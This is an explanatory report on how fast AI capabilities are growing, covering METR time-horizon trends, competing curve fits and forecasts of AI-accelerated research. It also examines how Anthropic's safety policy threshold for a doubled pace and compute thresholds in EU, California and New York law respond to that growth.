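| UK AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity | Up to late 2025 | About 8 months | – |
| METR's evaluation-design task | Research judgment | 2025 to 2026 | None: grades show only rank | – |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | October 2025 to November 2026 | None: score stops at 100% (2.5% to 41.3%) | – |
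| Epoch AI's test on its own work | Research and analysis | November 2026 | None: one date, and a percentage | – |

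## Is progress steady, speeding up or levelling off?

A doubling time works as a forecast only if the pace stays the same, and on most measures it hasn't. Progress sped up in 2024, at least on work that a computer can check, and it had not levelled off by November 2026. It is harder to say whether progress is now speeding up again or about to slow down, because curves that fit the same past data can give very different forecasts.

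### Why different curves fit the same points

An S-curve has a ceiling, but for years it can look just like an exponential. For a time horizon h, the usual formula is

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, t is the date, t₀ is the turning point and r sets how steep the curve is. Long before the turning point, h grows almost exactly exponentially, with a doubling time of ln 2 / r. When h has reached a tenth of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only 11% higher. At the turning point, where the S-curve has reached half its ceiling, the exponential is twice as high.

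A single measurement can be off by about a factor of two. On METR's original tasks, METR (2026) estimates GPT-5's time horizon at 138 minutes, with an interval from 68 to 281. One measurement like this could not distinguish the two curves, even at the turning point.

Growth can also be faster than exponential. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. After 21 months, the horizon would be about 30% longer than with steady doublings, which is again within the error. But the shrinking doubling times add up to only 70 months, so the horizon would become infinite at that point, when steady doublings would have multiplied it by about 1,000.

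Kwa and colleagues compared their exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, and both fitted badly. They chose not to fit an S-curve or a double exponential because they had only 12 frontier models, and an exponential with two constants already accounted for at least 96% of the variation. A third constant would probably have fitted noise. METR adds that when only the left side of an S-curve is visible, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling. That is a good reason not to forecast a plateau from the chart, but it isn't evidence against one.

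### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It used four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML V2.

The simplest of the eight curves was a single straight line, which for the time horizon means a constant doubling time. Another let the line change slope at a date chosen to fit the data, and a third fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five bent upwards, ranging from a slight acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date.

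Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict all the later data, then repeated this with one more observation each time. It decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the next six months. It also selected the data in four ways to check that it wasn't mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress, and the main conclusions held in all four.

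On three of the measures, progress since 2023 had clearly sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. For any single measure, though, several upward-bending curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The choice affects forecasts because the two lines imply a faster but steady pace from now on, while the curves imply progress that keeps speeding up.

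None of the eight curves has a ceiling, and only the two with line segments could have shown a slowdown, so the study doesn't test whether progress will level off. It is still good evidence against one steady pace since 2023.

WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line fitted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

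Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically. The WeirdML result suggests it may be narrower still. A computer can check WeirdML's code too, so if the exception is real, automatic checking alone isn't enough to produce the speed-up, which may depend on how closely a test resembles the conditions of training.

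### An S-curve with a turning point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make a direct case for levelling off in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models from METR's original data, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best fit put the curve's turning point at 6 June 2025. They consider both a coming plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

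Ge and colleagues' S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so it typically misses by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. But they fitted their curve to the horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which counts two misses as equal if they are off by the same ratio.

This means the fit depends almost entirely on models from late 2024 onwards. If a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 2 minutes instead of 2 seconds, it is wrong by a factor of 60 but adds only about 4 to the total squared error. A 10% miss on Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about 300. Over the short period that dominates the fit, horizons rise in an almost straight line, as does the middle of an S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they judged the curves on the same data they had fitted them to.

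Later models offer a better test. METR measured 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The S-curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes in June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours.

| Model | Date | Horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8–21 hours | 1.4 |
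| Claude Opus 4.5, version 1.1 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, version 1.1 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 3.6 |
| Best models, longer suite | November 2026 | About 40 hours | – | 12 |

The result for Opus 4.6, which METR published on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, refuted the S-curve. The result for Opus 4.5 didn't, because the curve's ceiling of 3.3 hours lies inside both of that model's intervals. The change of tasks doesn't explain why Opus 4.6 exceeded the ceiling. Version 1.1 of the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but a ceiling 55% higher would be 5.2 hours, still just below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6.

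### Does growth need new breakthroughs?

Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, in which the horizon is a product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here b(t) is the base model's ability, r(t) is the contribution of reasoning (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r follow S-curves, with estimated turning points in November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, scaling up base models had become too expensive, and reasoning kept the total growing for a while.

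A product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time. Suppose three technologies each double their contribution every year, so that together they multiply capability by 8 a year. When one levels off, the factor falls to 4. When a second does, it falls to 2, and growth stops when the last one reaches its ceiling. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their proof growth only slows, whereas METR's doubling time became shorter in 2024, which means growth sped up. The model Ge and colleagues fitted can reproduce that speed-up because it includes reasoning only from 2024.

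The fitted model stays close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. The middle of METR's forecast is a 167-hour horizon in mid-2029, which puts the trend at about 4 hours in July 2026. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours five months earlier, so both the fitted model and METR's trend were too low.

These failures don't settle the broader argument. Ge and colleagues argue that anyone who extends METR's line is in effect predicting more breakthroughs, and that exponential growth would end without them. This is plausible, since the Transformer and then reasoning each seem to have made a large difference, and there is no guarantee of another such advance.

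The argument is hard to test because people can attribute any further growth to a new technology afterwards, unless someone says in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how much it can add. Ge and colleagues leave the question of the next breakthrough to experts in the field, and admit that their assumption of multiplying technologies still needs validation.

A technology can also approach its limit while the time horizon keeps doubling. Sinha and colleagues describe how small gains in accuracy compound over many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is 99.5% accurate has an even chance of completing 138. Half a percentage point of accuracy has doubled the length of task the model can complete. Accuracy can rise by at most another half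 point, but the length could double many more times.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI makes AI research faster, the resulting models can speed it up further. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks this process is well under way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the change. It concludes that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2^0.8.

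This surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at under 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define its arrival as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

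Lifland and colleagues get dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its judgment about what to try) gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending what staff report about their productivity gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their older model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027.

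These methods are less independent than they look, because several rely on information from Anthropic, much of which outsiders can't check. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. The low end of METR's range is a total speed-up of 1.3. AI's part of that would be 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2, which is the value Lifland and colleagues use for May 2026 in one of their forecasts. If the low end is right, most of the large change between May and November would disappear.

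Speeding up progress by 1.7 times would also take a large rise in researchers' productivity, because research needs compute as well as people. Soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up progress by about 1.2 times. If the same relation holds for larger gains, a 1.7-times speed-up would require them to be almost 4 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, but Todd doubts it, partly because METR found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them.

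Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to recognise an acceleration from one model. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, it represented six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run that Anthropic could not keep repeating. In November, dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). Part of what looks like a lasting acceleration could therefore be a one-time jump.

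Combined revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic also seems to be accelerating, but much of the acceleration could come from Anthropic's rising share. Todd calculates that their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. Even if both rates stay constant, the total grows faster each year as Anthropic makes up more of it. For example, if one company earns 100 and triples its revenue every year while another earns 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third.

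### What could slow progress down

Reinforcement learning can grow quickly only while it uses a small part of a company's compute. If it takes 1% of a training budget, the company can multiply it by 100 while only doubling the budget. After that, it can grow only as fast as total compute. OpenAI and Anthropic expected to keep up the growth rate of reinforcement learning for one or two years, a period that ends by early 2027.

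METR's latest doubling time is longer than the one version 1.1 gave for models since 2024. That could be the start of the slowdown, but the change of tasks could explain it equally well.

Growth in total compute may also slow. Using OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues expected a slowdown to delay a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also expect training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, before counting any help from AI. Todd reports that the price of renting computing power, which had been falling by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months. The rise could reflect a chip shortage, which would slow progress, but prices would also rise if AI were making each chip more valuable.

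The two forces could cancel out. If limits on compute lengthened the doubling time from 4 months to 7, and AI's help then made progress 1.7 times as fast, the doubling time would be 4.1 months. The trend would look steady on a chart even though its causes had changed.

### How much an error in the pace costs

Rearranging the formula for a doubling time d gives the time T needed to go from a horizon h₀ to a longer one H:

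T = d · log₂(H / h₀)

An error in d changes T by the same percentage. A twofold error in h₀ adds or removes just one doubling.

OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a one-month horizon would take eight more doublings. The table starts from a doubling time of 218 days, a little over seven months.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time needed | Date reached |
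|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 minutes | 218 days | 8 | 4.8 years | September 2029 |
| 19.5 minutes | 218 days | 9 | 5.4 years | April 2030 |
| 39 minutes | 436 days | 8 | 9.6 years | June 2034 |
| 39 minutes | 109 days | 8 | 2.4 years | April 2027 |

Halving the starting horizon adds 0.6 years to the forecast, while doubling the doubling time adds 4.8. With eight doublings to go, a 12.5% error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date as much as a twofold error in the horizon. With two doublings to go, as from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, the doubling time would have to be off by 50% to have the same effect. Errors in the current horizon therefore matter more than they did, relative to errors in the doubling time.

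The 109 days in the last row is also METR's estimate from its original tasks for models since 2024, so forecasters had a real choice between 2027 and 2029. At 218 days per doubling, o1's 39 minutes would have grown to about 6 hours by November 2026, not 40 hours. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% range only about two years wide for when AI would reach a one-month horizon, but they said this range left out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether the tasks represent real work.

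*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes two "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons to predict when AI will automate coding. The first is that it is unclear what time horizon automation would require, or whether any finite one would be enough. The second is that people disagree strongly about whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, which can lead to vastly different predicted dates.

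### How recent forecasts have done

Forecasters have missed in both directions. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over 2 hours. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and later revised that figure to about 75%. But the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their group's forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the previous forecast.

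The clearest check is a forecast that Cotra made on 14 January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about 5 hours on METR's software tasks. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. She set the median a little above the long-run trend in case the faster recent trend was real.

Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, more than double that of Opus 4.5, which had come out two and a half months before it. Of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that a horizon of 24 hours was no longer very plausible for the end of the year, and guessed over 100 hours instead.

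The 40 hours reported in November is at the top of her January range and well short of her March guess, although METR measured it on different tasks. Her January forecast relied on a trend that was already out of date, and her March forecast relied heavily on a single, very uncertain measurement. At METR's latest pace, going from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five more months.

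## How have AI companies tied their safety policies to the pace of progress?

AI companies have built the pace of progress into their safety policies in two ways. From 2023, they used growth in effective compute to decide when to test a model again. By 2026, Anthropic was also treating the pace itself as a warning sign, with a threshold that is met if progress becomes twice as fast and AI is plausibly the cause.

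### Testing again after a fixed amount of growth

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of training. It also promised tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and better tools. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, required tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

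If effective compute grows by a factor G each year, it takes 12 · ln M / ln G months to grow by a factor M. According to estimates from around that time, training compute was growing by a factor of about 4.4 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3, which makes G about 13. With today's growth in compute and Ho's best guess for efficiency, G is 50.

| Company | Increase that required a test | Months at 13× a year | Months at 50× a year |
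|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2× | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 8.3 | 5.5 |

One advantage of scheduling tests by a multiple of effective compute, rather than by a fixed date, is that the tests come closer together if progress speeds up. But the company has to know how fast its effective compute is growing. Over Ho's 80% range for efficiency, a fourfold increase takes 3 to 7 months.

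A company's models improve in jumps, so the compute multiples that triggered tests mattered most during training. Suppose a company trains a new model with ten times the compute of the last one it tested, using the same methods. The company has to test the new model 40% of the way through the run, when it passes the fourfold mark. If the new model uses only three times as much compute, it never reaches that mark, and the company has to test it only when the scheduled deadline arrives.

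With the slope of 0.45 that Whitfill and colleagues measured, a fourfold increase in effective compute makes the time horizon 1.9 times as long. Anthropic's rule therefore allowed the time horizon to nearly double between tests. OpenAI's rule allowed it to reach 1.4 times its previous length, and Google DeepMind's allowed 2.2 times.

Anthropic kept the fourfold rule when it revised its policy in October 2024, but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its multiple with a commitment to test its most powerful models regularly. OpenAI dropped its multiple in April 2025 and turned to automated tests that it could run more often.

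Testing at set multiples of effective compute suited a time when companies improved their models mainly by pretraining bigger ones. Gains from reinforcement learning also count towards effective compute in principle, but someone has to estimate how much extra pretraining would have produced the same improvement. A promise to test "regularly" removes the need for that estimate but makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a test is overdue.

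### Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold for AI that automates research and development in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, which Anthropic defines as fitting two years of baseline progress into one. The doubling counts only if it is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of it, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration should it continue.

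Defining the doubling in years, as reaching in one year the level that the old trend would have reached in two, still leaves the result dependent on the scale used to measure capability. Converting a level from index points to hours doesn't change whether a model has reached it. But someone has to extend the old trend past the point where the pace changed to estimate the level it would have reached, and a straight line in points may not be straight on another scale.

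The baseline matters at least as much. Anthropic compares the current pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. On Epoch AI's index, for example, a pace of 29 points a year would be 3.5 times the rate before April 2024 but only 1.9 times the rate after it. If the baseline is the fastest earlier period, an advance that people made without significant help from AI doesn't count towards the threshold. But if AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, a baseline that includes 2025 is too fast and makes the acceleration look smaller than it is.

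A policy tied to the pace of progress also has to specify how long a faster pace must last. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the jump at Claude Mythos Preview at more than eight months of progress in two, though another estimate is six. Eight months in two is four times the normal pace, but if progress then ran at its normal rate for the other ten months of the year, the year's average would be only 1.5 times normal. The same analysis gives two reasons why such a jump might not last or might be smaller than it looks. Mythos Preview may have used more compute than the trend would suggest, and Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks than to Epoch AI's.

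Finally, a company has to choose how much of the doubling AI must cause. If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration on a logarithmic scale, the overall pace has to reach about 2.4 times its earlier level before AI alone has doubled it. Anthropic requires only that AI's part in the doubling be substantial, so hiring or a lucky idea can supply the rest.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had far better information about Anthropic's pace than outsiders usually get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member had declined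 a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR's access was limited. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. METR instead used their benchmark scores and dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it.

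Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

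That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This is the problem of equal steps again, and it matters more than the error in the scores. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that hardly anything has happened, while 2.9 would mean that Anthropic went far beyond its threshold.

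When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic's acceleration is smaller than 1.9. If its models are less tuned to benchmarks, the comparison with other developers is less informative, but 1.9 could still be right.

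The unreleased models make a one-time jump less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could support a jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. He also points out that estimates of the acceleration rose as Anthropic released more information, from at least 1.5 in one model's system card (the safety document published with a model) to about 1.7 in another, and then to METR's 1.9.

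However, some of the added points may not be independent. dprkay noticed that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and suspects that each pair comes from the same pretrained model. The scores in each pair differ by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace.

METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is harder to check. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but with AI they now try far more ideas. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

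Readers can't verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to keep other developers from learning how to go faster. That is a plausible reason, particularly for a company worried about a race, but the evidence left for the public is weaker. It supports some acceleration but can't establish that the pace has doubled.

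### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The gain can also shrink at each of the several steps between writing code and producing a more capable model.

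AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same function. In METR's trial with open-source developers in early 2025, finished changes contained between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when the developers could use AI. People also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, because programs now take little effort to make, and many of these programs aren't very useful.

Even useful code is only part of research. Suppose a researcher spends half the day programming and half thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. If programming took no time but each project still needed as much of the other work, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects.

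Economists often use a less strict formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which more of one input can partly make up for less of another:

research output = code^a × other work^(1−a)

If programming makes up half of the work, a is 0.5, and 8 times the code with the same amount of other work multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. If only half of the new lines are useful, output rises by a factor of √4, or 2. If all of them are useful, 8 times the code multiplies output by 1.9 when a is 0.3 and by 4.3 when a is 0.7.

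Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so algorithmic progress speeds up by less than their productivity does. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, which makes the speed-up in algorithmic progress the square root of the speed-up in labour. If labour speeds up by a factor of 2.8, algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast. Better algorithms account for only part of the growth in effective compute, and the rest comes from growth in training compute. If the algorithms' share is between a half and two thirds, overall progress becomes about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

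Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate. For AI to double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast, which would require labour to speed up 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. She defines a tenfold speed-up as researchers doing everything ten times faster, including thinking and talking. She says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

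Anthropic staff said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is close to Cotra's estimate. They gave their answers as emoji votes in informal Slack polls, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. Staff had already reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview in April. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a gain of that size very unlikely, if it meant that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything.

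The factor of 2.8 from the code is far below the factor of 10 from the overall pace. Some of the difference could be real, because the code figure is from the spring and the calculation assumes that AI helps only with programming. Or AI could be responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Most of the evidence that would help decide between these explanations is redacted.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

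Anthropic's account of its own acceleration changed several times in 2026. In a February risk report, the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument, which relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it, which is the situation a threshold on pace is meant to catch.

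In August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. It had become less confident that the speedup was below twofold because its most concrete tests were saturating, Benzinga (2026) reported. The private version of the report was more equivocal. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a speedup above 2x plausible.

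METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

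By November, Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, had read the report alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

Anthropic gave its formal answer in documents for its planned public share sale. On 2 November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 9 November, it said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, it said it had decided the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed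 from current models.

The two statements are compatible, because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Anthropic's determination therefore leaves open whether the pace had already doubled. No available measurement could settle that, because estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 and the threshold is 2. I think Anthropic was right to let an expectation count, because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them, and waiting for a clear result would defeat the purpose of a warning. The drawback is that nobody outside the company can check the decision, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

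Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. According to Zinner, its plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to watch for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Anthropic also plans to check systematically whether its models are aligned, do more ambitious security research, and write risk reports for outsiders to review. The policy contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

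## How have laws dealt with fast growth in AI?

The laws on frontier models in the EU, California and New York classify models by training compute. Unlike Anthropic's policy, none of them has a threshold for the pace of progress. Each law sets a fixed number of operations, which doesn't adjust automatically however fast AI improves, and makes someone responsible for reviewing later whether the number still makes sense.

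### The EU's threshold and its reviews

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 51* (European Commission) presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that create this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing, from what the model can do, that it poses no systemic risk. Crossing the threshold therefore shifts the burden of proof to the developer. The Commission can also designate models itself.

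The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, puts the cost of a training run that reaches the Act's threshold at tens of millions of euros. It adds that the Commission can update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models".

To change the threshold, the Commission would adopt a delegated act, which can change details of an EU law without a new law. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three, so a new threshold could be in force about six months after the Commission notifies them. Article 51 requires the Commission to make such changes "when necessary" and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, but it sets no date.

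The Commission's power to make these changes lasts five years from 1 August 2024. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, the power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects. If none of the three institutions acts, the Commission keeps the power and the threshold stays at 10^25.

The Act's scheduled reviews mostly concern other things. The European Commission's *Article 112* page lists them:

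- every year, whether to change the list of banned practices or the list of high-risk uses
- by August 2028 and every four years after that, whether high-risk uses need new subject areas, whether more systems need transparency duties, and how well supervision works
- by August 2029 and every four years after that, the Act as a whole.

No item mentions the compute threshold. The first scheduled review broad enough to include it is due in August 2029, five years after the Act entered into force.

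The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets shorter review intervals. Companies that sign it agree to assess at least every 12 months whether their safety framework is adequate. With some exceptions, they also agree to send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. Between full evaluations, they run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they may define by time, training compute or stage of development, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2023. But signing is voluntary, and Parliament and the Council describe such codes as having "limited legal effect".

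In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the AI Act institutionalises uncertainty instead of resolving it. He says "systemic risk" serves more as a stand-in for what regulators don't know about these models than as a concrete threshold for intervention. This seems a fair description of the legal category. It also partly explains why the compute threshold matters so much in practice, since that threshold is the only part of the definition that a developer can check with arithmetic.

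### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those with revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update these definitions, so that "frontier model" still applies to models at the frontier and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced companies. The department sends its recommendations to the Legislature, which does not have to adopt them.

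Earlier proposals would have let officials change the definitions themselves. California State Assembly staff described amendments to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, that would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" starting the same year, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final version of SB 53 leaves the decision with elected legislators, which gives the definitions more democratic authority but makes them slower to change. A recommendation made in January 2027 could become law that autumn and would normally take effect in January 2028. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, by then it will be nearly 40 times what it was when the governor signed SB 53.

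New York has moved towards California's approach. Its RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). The amended law dropped the cost test for models. It also defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, using the same $500 million threshold as California (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The governor has signed the changes, which take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

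The New York State Assembly's version of the amendments, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. From January 2028, the office must report every year and include "recommended updates to this article, if any". It can write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements, but it has no express power to change the definitions.

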